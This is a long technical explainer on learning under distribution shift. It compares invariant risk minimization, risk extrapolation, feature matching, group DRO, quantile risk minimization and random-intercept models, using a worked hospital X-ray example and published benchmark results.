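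A predictor that uses only the scanner mark has a weight of 1.73, the log-odds for its pooled accuracy of 85%. In a hospital where the mark is right for a fraction q of patients, the slope is 1.73 × (0.85 − q). The slope is −0.087 in A, where bolder predictions would reduce the loss, and +0.087 in B, where more cautious ones would. The squared slopes add up to 0.015. For a predictor that uses only the opacity, with a weight of 1.10, both slopes are zero. But the mark has the lower average log loss, 0.42 against 0.56, so the opacity has the lower objective only when λ exceeds about 19.

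A large λ can also make training harder. When the weight on the opacity is zero, the penalty is zero too, because multiplying an output of zero changes nothing. As the weight grows, the penalty rises and then falls, reaching zero again only at a weight of 1.10. If training starts near zero with a very large λ, it may never get past this hump. *Fishr* (2021), which proposes a related method, lists the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues chose for their image experiment after a random search over 50 combinations. λ was about 91,257, and it took effect only after 190 iterations of ordinary training.

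### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues compare the losses themselves in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). If a predictor relies on an unstable feature, its loss should differ between environments. The simpler version of their method, V-REx, penalises that difference:

minimise Σₑ R_e + λ · Var(R₁, …, R_m).

The mark-only predictor has a log loss of 0.34 in A and 0.51 in B, while the opacity predictor has a log loss of 0.56 in both. A large enough λ selects the opacity predictor, even though this raises the loss in every training hospital.

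The word "extrapolation" comes from a second version, MM-REx, which minimises the worst weighted sum of the training losses. The weights must add up to 1, but they may be negative, down to a chosen limit. With weights between 0 and 1, the sums describe mixes of A and B, none of which resembles hospital C. Negative weights allow a sum to describe C, whose distribution is exactly eight times that of B minus seven times that of A. Applying the same weights to the mark's training error rates gives its error rate in C, 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%. The opacity's error rate stays at 8 × 25% − 7 × 25% = 25%.

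Negative weights extend only the differences seen between training environments. If A and B differ only in how they use the portable scanner, no choice of weights prepares the model for a hospital where opacities mean something else. Someone must also choose how negative the weights may be. According to *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), Krueger and colleagues preferred the variance penalty in practice because it was smoother to optimise.

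Equal losses are also the wrong goal if outcomes are noisier in some environments. In the regression example with noise variances of 10 and 20, the correct predictor has unequal losses, so V-REx penalises it, although IRM does not. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but claim that V-REx has an advantage under covariate shift, when some kinds of patient are rare in training. Invariance alone does not help there, because a rule based on all of x is already invariant, but equalising the losses can force a simple model to give more weight to the environment it fits badly.

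A theoretical paper, *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026), compares the two penalties when a feature's weight is close to zero. The IRMv1 penalty depends on the average squared strength of the feature's relation to the outcome, so it discourages both stable and unstable features. If the environments start with equal losses, the V-REx penalty depends on how much that strength varies between environments. This would help explain why IRMv1 needs a period of ordinary training first.

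### Matching the distribution of features

Another family of methods uses the environment labels to match the distribution of the features, P(Φ), across environments, whereas IRM is designed to match P(Y | Φ). In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a second network is trained to predict the environment from Φ(x), and Φ is adjusted until those predictions fail. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, penalises differences in feature covariance between environments.

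In the pneumonia example, matching leads to the wrong feature. Half of the images in each hospital carry the scanner mark, so its distribution is the same in A and B. Matching distributions therefore does not penalize the mark, and training favors it because it predicts better than the opacity.

| Features kept | Average training loss | Same P(Y given the features) in A and B | Same loss in A and B | Same feature distribution in A and B |
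|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | yes | yes | yes |
| X1 (opacity) | 0.56 | yes | yes | yes |
| X2 (scanner mark) | 0.42 | no | no | yes |
| Both | 0.35 | no | no | no |

Matching feature distributions causes a different error when the outcome rates differ. Suppose that half of the patients have pneumonia in one hospital and 90% in another, and that the X-ray always shows whether a patient has it. If the features have the same distribution in both hospitals, so do the predictions. A model that is perfect in the first hospital then predicts pneumonia for half of the patients in the second. At best, it is right about that half and about the 10% who are healthy, for an accuracy of 60%. A model trained on the pooled data would have been right about everyone. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same rates and give a maximum accuracy of 20%, but this appears to be a mistake. In general, the error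 rates in the two hospitals must add up to at least the difference between their outcome rates, which is 40 percentage points here.

Some methods avoid this problem by matching the features across environments separately for patients with and without the disease. In the pneumonia example, this keeps the opacity and drops the mark. But P(Φ | Y) and P(Y | Φ) can both be stable only in special cases, such as when every environment has the same outcome rate. The sepsis flag described earlier catches 90% of septic patients in both hospitals, so matching within each outcome would keep it. IRM would reject it, because a flagged patient is more likely to have sepsis in the hospital where sepsis is more common. If instead the mix of patients changes but a given X-ray indicates the same probability of disease everywhere, the image satisfies IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues show that matching within each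 outcome almost always discards the image in that case.

The choice between the two kinds of stability depends on how the data arise. If the disease produces the features, a change in its prevalence does not change P(x | y). If the features determine the outcome, a change in their distribution does not change P(y | x). An opacity is an effect of pneumonia, so it satisfies IRM in the example only because the pneumonia rate is the same in A and B.

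### The Colored MNIST experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRM on simulated regression problems with ten causes and ten effects of the outcome. With 1,000 samples from each of three environments, IRM estimated the coefficients more accurately than pooled training and invariant causal prediction in all eight variants, often by orders of magnitude.

Their better-known test was Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit task that was the source of the percentages for hospitals A, B and C. The results below are averages over ten runs.

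| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 closed most of the gap to the model that never saw the colours, using only the difference between the 90% and 80% environments. This was the central evidence for the method in 2019. The task was built to satisfy every assumption of the method. The digit shape has the same relation to the label in every environment, and the single unstable feature reverses its relation to the label at test time. The learned predictor still was not fully invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the same output corresponded to different label probabilities in different environments, particularly at extreme outputs, where there were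 few images.

Other versions of the task gave worse results. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on digits in two colours per class, mixed 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than pooled training, although a model trained on grey images worked perfectly. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a test loss of 0.69 for the penalised form of IRMv1 on two versions of Colored MNIST. Predicting 50% for every image gives the same loss, which suggests that training got stuck at zero. Optimising the same objective with a different procedure lowered the loss to 0.47 on one version but left it at 0.69 on the other.

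Arjovsky and colleagues did not expect large gains on photographs that people label by looking at them, for much the same reason Zhu and colleagues later gave. They saw more promise when the label comes from elsewhere, such as an X-ray paired with the patient's biopsy result.

### More unstable features than environments

With two hospitals and many unstable features, a combination of those features can look stable by coincidence. Suppose two measurements average +m for patients with pneumonia and −m for the others, and within each group they are independent with a variance of 1. In hospital A, m is 2 for the first measurement and 1 for the second, and in hospital B these values are swapped. Neither measurement is stable, but their sum averages +3 or −3 in both hospitals, with the same variance, so it passes any test of invariance, and its sign gives the correct diagnosis for 98% of patients.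 In a new hospital where m is −1 for both measurements, the sign is correct for only 8%.

A third training hospital where m is 2 for both measurements would show that the sum is unstable, because it would average ±4 there. No other combination of the two measurements would have the same strength in all three hospitals. In general, each environment adds one equation that a misleading combination must satisfy, and each unstable feature adds one weight that can be adjusted to satisfy the equations.

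*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives an exact threshold for the number of environments IRM needs. In the paper's model, the outcome generates some features in the same way in every environment and d_e unstable features in ways that vary. Both kinds are normally distributed, the input is a linear mixture of them, and there is unlimited data from each of E environments. If E > d_e, the IRM solution uses only the invariant features. If E ≤ d_e, it also uses unstable ones, and there is a predictor that uses only unstable features, satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

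Colored MNIST has two environments and one unstable feature, so it meets this threshold. Hospital images probably don't, because scanner models, markings, patient positions and image processing can all vary, and five hospitals would be enough for at most four independent unstable features. Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a result for the linear case in which the required number of environments grows with the number of input dimensions, but they observed that two were often enough in practice.

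For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that follows the invariant rule near the training data and the pooled rule everywhere else. High-dimensional data lie close to their environment's average, so almost no training example falls in the region where the two rules differ, and the difference barely affects the penalty. If a new environment's average is different enough, almost all of its data fall in that region, and the predictor behaves like one trained on pooled data. If the unstable relations are also reversed, its accuracy is close to zero. More training environments help only if they come close to covering the possible new ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists and scores almost as well as the best one, but not that training a neural network would find it. They derive similar results for V-REx and other alternatives.

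### A zero penalty without invariance

IRMv1 has another problem that more environments may not solve. Its penalty only checks whether scaling all the predictions by the same factor would reduce the loss. If the predictions are too extreme for some patients and too moderate for others, the two errors can cancel in the penalty.

A variant of the pneumonia example makes the cancellation visible. Let the opacity be right for 90% of patients in every hospital, and leave the mark at 90% in A, 80% in B and 10% in C. Code the outcome as +1 or −1 and measure squared error. The invariant predictor is 0.8·X1, with a loss of 0.36 everywhere. The predictor

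0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2

also has a penalty of zero in both training hospitals, and its losses there are lower, 0.24 and 0.30. IRMv1 therefore prefers it, however large λ is. In C its loss is 0.76, not much better than the 0.85 from pooled training. When the opacity and the mark are both present, it implies a 98% probability of pneumonia, but the true probability in C is 50%.

The slope for this predictor is also zero in C and in every other hospital that differs only in the reliability of the mark, so adding such hospitals to the training data would not rule it out. The full IRM constraint would reject it with just A and B, as would a penalty on unequal losses. If the opacity is right for only 75% of patients, as in the original example, no predictor of this kind can treat the two outcomes symmetrically, so an experiment with those percentages could not have revealed the flaw.

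Kamath and colleagues (2021) identified this gap between the full IRM constraint and its practical linear form in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* They show that it appears even in very simple problems modelled on the ones that motivated IRM, and that IRM can do worse than pooled training in a new environment. They also show that IRM can find the right invariance and still choose a poor predictor, because the loss itself varies between environments. Among their versions of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 failed most visibly in those where they swapped the roles, making colour the stable feature and the digit the unstable one.

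### Attempts at repair

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* replaces the IRMv1 constraint with a related one called MRI. On the two versions of Colored MNIST, MRI reached test losses of 0.64 and 0.29, close to the 0.58 and 0.24 of a reference model with access to the right answer. Pooled training gave losses of 1.44 and 0.73.

Another repair is for tasks in which the stable features completely determine the label. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for models that face shifts between data sources, describes a 2021 proposal by Ahuja and colleagues to limit how much information the representation may carry, so that it has less room for unstable features. The paper also advises caution about IRM outside constructed tasks, citing a study by Dranker and colleagues in which IRM was little better than pooled training at predicting whether one sentence follows from another. It notes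 that the results depend on the sample size and on how common and how strong the unstable relation is.

Recent applied work tends to favour V-REx. *RMBRec* (2026), a product recommendation system, compares IRMv1, a simplified version called IRMv2, and REx on data from three shopping sites, and describes REx as the more stable and practical choice. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng et al. (2026) also call REx more stable in practice. They apply the general idea to training small language models on the reasoning of larger ones, where they found no existing invariance method.

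Greater stability in training is useful, but it answers only part of the criticism. A better penalty can rule out the predictor in the 90% example, but not the sum of the two measurements in the previous example, because that sum is perfectly invariant in both training hospitals. To reject the sum, the learner needs another hospital or an outside reason to distrust the measurements. Recommendation data also don't show how any of these penalties would perform in a new hospital.

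### When no relation is the same everywhere

All these methods assume that some useful relation is stable, but a direct environment effect can make that false. Suppose that half of the patients in each hospital have an opacity, and that doctors in A diagnose pneumonia more readily. They diagnose it in 80% of patients with an opacity and 30% of those without, compared with 70% and 20% in B. No invariant predictor exists in this case. A predictor that uses the opacity isn't invariant because the same finding implies a different probability of diagnosis in each hospital, and one that ignores it isn't invariant because the overall rates also differ, at 55% in A and 45% in B.

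With enough data, invariant causal prediction rejects every subset here and reports no causes. Peters and colleagues regard that as correct because the method reports nothing false, but it leaves no variables to predict with. IRMv1 and V-REx don't detect the problem. Pooled training predicts 75% with an opacity and 25% without, which is five points too low for every patient in A and five points too high for every patient in B. The errors cancel in the slope that IRMv1 penalises, and the average losses that V-REx compares are equal in the two hospitals. Both penalties are therefore zero, and both methods do no better or worse than pooling.

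Direct effects can also make a set with a non-causal feature look invariant in the tests. Peters and colleagues suggest a remedy for when only a few environments have an unusual mechanism for the outcome. If at most two of ten hospitals apply different criteria, a subset of features can count as stable when it passes in some group of eight or more hospitals. This doesn't require knowing in advance which hospitals differ. The resulting predictor would still be wrong in the two exceptions and in any new hospital like them. The remedy fails when every hospital has its own criteria, because no such group exists.

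## Training for the worst group

Some methods don't need any relation between features and outcome to be stable. Suppose a developer doesn't know the mix of patients at deployment. The developer can divide the training data into groups and look for the rule whose loss in its worst group is as low as possible. If R_g is a model's expected loss in group g, and a new population contains the groups in proportions q_g, the loss in that population is

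Σ_g q_g R_g ≤ max_g R_g,

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The largest group loss therefore limits the loss in every possible mix. No lower limit would be valid, since one possible mix consists entirely of the worst group. Unlike a model that takes the group as an input, one trained this way doesn't need the group label for new patients.

### The objective and its weight update

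Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this approach for large neural networks. The method is called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. It chooses the model's parameters θ by

minimize over θ: max_g (average loss of θ on the training examples in group g).

Which group is worst can change as the model improves, so their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and updates the weights along with the model. At each step it picks a group at random, draws an example from it and computes the loss ℓ. It then

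1. multiplies that group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1;
2. takes an ordinary gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.1. After one update for each group, the weights are 48% and 52%. After ten, they are 31% and 69% if the losses haven't changed. An earlier algorithm trained only on the group that was currently worst, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable. They prove that if the loss is convex, their version approaches the best possible worst-group loss at a rate of 1/√T after T steps. Neural network losses aren't convex, so for networks the evidence has to come from experiments.

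### Why large networks need strong regularization

The two image datasets that Sagawa and colleagues used became the standard tests. To make Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images consist of 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognize blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 24,267 blond people are men. Each group is a combination of the outcome and the unstable feature, which is the background in Waterbirds and sex in CelebA.

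A large network can memorize all the training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, so it is nearly optimal for both pooled training and group DRO, even if it does badly on new images from the small groups. *Regularization*, which here means anything that keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly, forces a trade-off between groups, so the two objectives lead to different models. Sagawa and colleagues either raised the penalty on large weights to 1,000 or 10,000 times its usual strength or stopped training after one pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in the worst group of the test data.

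| Training settings | Waterbirds, pooled | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, pooled | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Best settings on validation data | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |

Regularization made pooled training worse, because a network that can't fit everything gets the lowest average loss by fitting the rare groups poorly. The CelebA results closely fit the explanation that memorization removes group DRO's advantage. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO was already 17 points better than pooled training with standard settings, so memorization can't have removed all of its advantage there.

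Even with a strong penalty, the model overfit small groups more than large ones. In Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

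### Balancing the groups instead

The pooled models in these early results were weak. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method. They also tested two simpler ways of using group labels. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, while reweighting keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often. They also added two text datasets: CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic comments, and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another.

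| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Reweighting groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 69.9% | 78.0% |

Group DRO's advantage over pooled training shrank from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. The three methods that use group labels did not differ significantly on any dataset except MultiNLI, even though subsampling used only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 5,548 of the 162,770 CelebA images.

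Subsampling also depends much less on regularization. Without early stopping or strong weight penalties, it lost 1.5 points on average, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12.0 for reweighting. Theory explains this for linear models that can separate the classes perfectly. After long training, such a model's boundary depends only on the examples closest to it, and deleting examples can change which ones those are, while giving them more weight doesn't.

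In MultiNLI, negation words such as "never" are associated with contradiction, but only 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic for an unstable relation this mild. Subsampling discards 96% of the MultiNLI data.

Their most practical finding is that worst-group accuracy depends heavily on whether settings are chosen with group labels. For every method in the table, including pooled training, they used a validation set with group labels to choose when to stop training and which settings to keep. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell from 80.5% to 65.6% for group DRO and from 73.5% to 57.9% for pooled training. A pooled model chosen with group labels therefore did better on the worst group than a group DRO model chosen without them. Choosing settings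 is unusually easy on Waterbirds, because its validation images are balanced between backgrounds. A hospital that sets aside part of its own skewed archive for validation would have very few patients from the rarest group.

### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both image datasets. *ProME* (2026) includes them in its main evaluation, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) adds newer ones, such as UrbanCars and Spawrious. The reported results for group DRO have hardly changed. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, only two to three points below the averages. Methods that have all the group labels have little left to gain, so ProME and other recent methods try to get similar results without group labels on the training data.

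A good score on these datasets is weak evidence about other tasks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the ranking of methods on Waterbirds agreed only mildly with the ranking on CelebA. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. MultiNLI, where group DRO had its clearest win, failed one of their validity tests because its rankings were no closer to those of similar benchmarks than to those of dissimilar ones. *SpurLens* (2025) adds that Waterbirds suits multimodal language models poorly. These models were not trained on its skewed images, and they may be confused by birds pasted onto backgrounds.

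Simple balancing remains competitive with group DRO, but recent comparisons disagree on which works better. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found similar results for group DRO and balanced resampling on four datasets. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that its more refined reweighting beats group DRO with fewer group labels. But *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected more errors than retraining only a network's last layer on a small balanced subset, though it took longer. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that, with one type of image network, the success of last-layer retraining also depended on whether the balancing discarded, repeated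 or reweighted examples.

### The choice of groups decides the result

All of these experiments use groups that combine the outcome with a known unstable feature. Someone with data from several hospitals would more naturally use the hospitals as groups. The example of the opacity (X1) and the scanner mark (X2) shows how much the choice of groups matters.

| Group | Error of X1 (opacity) | Error of X2 (scanner mark) |
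|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 25% | 10% |
| Hospital B | 25% | 20% |
| Pneumonia, mark | 25% | 0% |
| Pneumonia, no mark | 25% | 100% |
| No pneumonia, mark | 25% | 100% |
| No pneumonia, no mark | 25% | 0% |

With hospitals as groups, the highest error in any group is 20% for X2 and 25% for X1, so the worst-case solution still follows the scanner mark. Group DRO moves all its weight to hospital B, because even the best rule for B has a higher loss in B than in A. It therefore learns the same rule as training on B alone, which is right for only 10% of patients in hospital C. Splitting each hospital by outcome does not change this, because X2 still errs in at most 20% of any group.

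With groups formed by outcome and scanner mark, X2 is wrong for every patient in two of the four groups, so the worst-case solution relies on X1. Balancing the groups gives the same solution here, because with equal weights the mark carries no information about pneumonia, and X1 is equally accurate in every group.

Alloula and colleagues tested almost this situation. One of their datasets uses chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs, with a pacemaker as the unstable feature. They selected the images so that the pacemaker agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of training patients of one sex and 80% of the other, but in only half of the test patients. A pooled model is then less accurate for one sex. Across their four datasets, pooled training had an average accuracy of 70.5% in the worse of the two groups (the sexes, in this dataset). Group DRO and resampling reached 69.4% when they used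 those same groups and 77.9% when they used groups formed by outcome and unstable feature. Only the seven-point gain is larger than the variation between runs. A gap in accuracy between two groups therefore doesn't show that they are the right groups for training.

Group DRO can still help when the recorded attribute is inexact. Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for pooled training with the same penalty. But someone had to suspect that an attribute of this kind mattered, and hospital archives rarely record every mark on an image.

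### New mixes and environments beyond them

The guarantee at the start of this section applies to a new population only if its distribution has the form

P_new(x, y) = Σ_g q_g P_g(x, y), with no q_g below zero.

When the groups are hospitals A and B, hospital D meets this condition, and X2 has an error of 15% there, within the 20% limit. Hospital C does not meet the condition, and X2 has an error of 90% there.

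Whether a hospital lies beyond the known mixes depends on how patients are grouped. If they are grouped by outcome and mark, C is a mix of the four groups, with 5% of its patients in each of the two groups where the mark agrees with the outcome and 45% in each of the other two. Opacities are equally reliable within these groups at every hospital, so C is only a new mix of them, and the 25% error limit for X1 holds. The limit would not hold at a hospital with poorer images, where the opacity is right for only 60% of patients. The error there would be 40% in every group, because P_g itself would have changed.

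*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested such a change by altering the mix of bird species within the smallest groups of Waterbirds. Although the four groups kept their names, worst-group accuracy dropped noticeably for most existing methods. The paper's own method, which also accounts for changes within groups, kept its accuracy, but it too has to assume how large those changes can be.

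### Planning for most environments

Worst-group training can also be too cautious. In the earlier case, patients with the same x have a 10% risk in group A and a 30% risk in group B. Under squared error, group DRO predicts 30% for everyone. It minimizes the larger of the two groups' losses, which is B's for any prediction between 10% and 30% because outcomes in B are harder to predict. The prediction for patients in A is then three times their true risk, even if they make up most of the population.

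Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, make a related objection about environments. The worst environment may be very unlikely, and no method can prepare for every conceivable one. They assume instead that training and deployment environments are draws from one population, such as all the hospitals that might adopt a model. A developer then chooses a probability α and solves

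minimize over f and t: t, subject to Pr_e(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α,

where R_e(f) is the loss of predictor f in a randomly drawn environment e. With α = 0.9, the aim is the lowest loss that the model will stay within at 90% of hospitals. Setting α to 1 gives the worst case, and 0.5 gives the median hospital.

If a fraction p of new hospitals resemble C and the rest resemble D, the method at α = 0.9 chooses X2 when p is below 10%, because X2's error is then at most 15% at nine out of ten hospitals. When p is above 10%, it chooses X1, which has an error of 25%. At p = 8%, the method chooses X2 even though its error is 90% at 8% of hospitals, because the quantile doesn't depend on how large the errors are at the worst 10% of hospitals.

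In practice the developer knows neither p nor the population. Eastwood and colleagues estimate the distribution from the training losses and smooth it so that it extends beyond the largest observed loss. As α approaches 1, the method favours predictors with equal losses in all environments, as risk extrapolation does. With only A and B, however, the choice between X1 and X2 depends heavily on the smoothing. Under one standard rule for the smoothing width, applied to the error rates, X1 replaces X2 once α passes about 0.88. Halving the width moves that point to about 0.97, and the developer cannot determine from two hospitals' data which width is right.

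Eastwood and colleagues report better results than competing methods on Colored MNIST and on datasets from WILDS and DomainBed, another collection of benchmarks, even with few training environments. They acknowledge that α loses its exact meaning with so few environments, because their guarantee needs many. For example, five hospitals drawn at random have a 77% chance of including none from the worst 5%, and it takes 59 hospitals to bring that chance below 5%.

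## Modelling the environment's effect and averaging over it

In the earlier example of two hospitals with different diagnostic habits, doctors in A diagnosed pneumonia ten points more often than doctors in B, whether or not the patient had an opacity. No predictor was invariant, but on the log-odds scale a single relation describes both hospitals, apart from a constant shift. An opacity adds 2.23 to the log-odds of a pneumonia diagnosis in both hospitals, and the log-odds are 0.54 higher in A than in B with or without an opacity.

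*Mixed-effects* models, also called multilevel models, treat such shifts as normal in data from several sources. The modeller estimates how much hospitals differ and averages over the differences when predicting for a new one, rather than searching for features that make the hospital irrelevant. This keeps every useful feature, including those whose meaning varies somewhat between hospitals. The predicted probabilities also account for uncertainty about the new hospital's practices.

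### The random-intercept model

The simplest version for a yes-or-no outcome is

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β·f(x) + γₑ, with γₑ drawn from N(0, σ²),

where f(x) can be the recorded features or the output of a neural network. The *random intercept* γₑ raises or lowers the log-odds for every patient in environment e by the same amount. A fixed group indicator does this too, but it describes only the groups in the training data. Here the learner also estimates σ, the standard deviation of the intercepts, which describes the whole population of hospitals that the training hospitals came from.

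The environment label is needed in training to estimate σ. The learner chooses α, β, f and σ to maximise the product, over hospitals, of

∫ [ Πᵢ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, γ) ] φ_σ(γ) dγ,

where i runs over the patients of one hospital and φ_σ is the density of N(0, σ²). The label determines which patients share a γ. If most patients in A have the diagnosis more often than their X-rays suggest, a high shared intercept explains this, and the estimate of σ rises. Without labels, the learner could hardly distinguish differences between hospitals from chance differences between patients.

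The labels also affect the estimate of β. Suppose that the hospitals are equally large and that 90% of A's patients and 10% of B's have an opacity. A model trained on the pooled data then predicts a diagnosis for 79% of patients with an opacity and 21% of those without. Part of this difference arises because most opacities come from the hospital that diagnoses more readily. The random-intercept model attributes that part to the hospitals and predicts about 75% and 25%.

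The learner has no outcomes from a new hospital, so it cannot estimate that hospital's γ. It instead uses the distribution of γ fitted to the training hospitals, which has variance σ². The mean is zero because α already contains the average level.

### An average hospital and the average over hospitals

Suppose α + β·f(x) is 2 for some patient. In a hospital with γ = 0, the patient's risk is 88%. If σ is 1.5, the risk is 97% in a hospital one standard deviation above the average and 62% in a hospital one standard deviation below. The fall of 26 points is larger than the rise of 9, so the average risk over all hospitals is lower than 88%.

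The exact average is an integral with no simple formula. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, give a standard approximation by Zeger and colleagues, which shrinks the log-odds towards zero:

average log-odds ≈ (α + β·f(x)) / √(1 + c²σ²), with c = 16√3/(15π) ≈ 0.588.

With σ = 1.5 the divisor is 1.33, so the log-odds fall from 2 to 1.5 and the predicted risk is about 82%. Numerical integration gives 81%.

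Dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign of the log-odds, so averaging has no effect on a prediction made at the 50% threshold. Slavutsky and Blei state this as a general result for binary outcomes, where the more probable label depends only on the fixed part, α + β·f(x). If a random-intercept model classifies more patients correctly at this threshold, it must therefore have learned a different fixed part in training. Averaging can change decisions at other thresholds. For example, a doctor who treats above 85% would treat this patient at a predicted risk of 88% but not at 82%.

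The averaged risk can also be far from the risk in a particular hospital. With σ = 1.5, the risk for this patient lies between 28% and 99% in 95% of hospitals. The model has the advantage of providing this range before the new hospital has recorded any outcomes.

### When averaging beats invariance

Slavutsky and Blei measure a predictor q by its average error over new environments drawn from the same population as the training environments. Their measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones and grows as they move apart. The average risk has two parts:

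average of KL( P(y | x, e) ‖ q(y | x) ) = average of KL( P(y | x) ‖ q(y | x) ) + average of KL( P(y | x, e) ‖ P(y | x) ).

A better predictor can reduce the first part to zero. The second part does not depend on q, so it remains for any predictor that lacks the environment label. In the original two-hospital example, where half of the patients in each hospital have an opacity, the best predictions without the label are 75% and 25%, and the second part is 0.0067.

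Pooled training with log loss also estimates P(y | x), but only for the mix of hospitals in the training data. Slavutsky and Blei use an explicit model because a fitted distribution of intercepts can describe unobserved hospitals, unlike an average over the observed ones. This difference is greatest when there are few training hospitals, but σ is also hard to estimate then. As the number of hospitals grows, the training mix approaches the population, and pooling has the same target as the explicit model.

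They also derive a condition for when averaging is better than seeking invariance. Let f_inv be the representation that makes the outcome depend as little as possible on the environment, and f_avg the one learned by the random-intercept model. Then f_avg retains more of the information needed to predict outcomes in new environments if

I(y; x | e, f_inv) − I(y; x | e, f_avg) > I(y; e | f_avg) − I(y; e | f_inv).

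Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The left side is the extra information about the outcome, within an environment, that the invariant representation discards. The right side is the extra dependence on the environment that the other representation allows.

In the two hospitals, I(y; e) is 0.0050 for an empty representation and 0.0067 for one that includes the opacity. Minimizing dependence on the hospital would therefore mean dropping the opacity. This would reduce the dependence by 0.0017 but lose 0.13 of information about the diagnosis, so averaging is clearly better here. Slavutsky and Blei prove that the two approaches agree when the environment has no direct effect, the input completely reveals the stable features, and the representation keeps nothing unnecessary.

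A random intercept does not protect against the scanner mark in the other example, because the hospitals differ in the mark's slope, not in their intercepts. The mark's weight in the log-odds is 2.20 in A, 1.39 in B and −2.20 in C. The model would rely on the mark and be right for only 10% of patients in C, just like pooled training. A random slope estimated from A and B would have a mean of 1.79 and a standard deviation of at most about 0.6, which places C about seven standard deviations below the mean. Slavutsky and Blei acknowledge that a single additive term misses such differences and propose richer models as future work.

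### Slavutsky and Blei's experiments

Slavutsky and Blei compared their neural random-intercept model with pooled training, IRM, V-REx and, for binary outcomes, CLoVE, which penalises differences in calibration between environments. In every experiment, their model did best on environments excluded from training. The comparisons come from the model's own developers, and several are hard to interpret.

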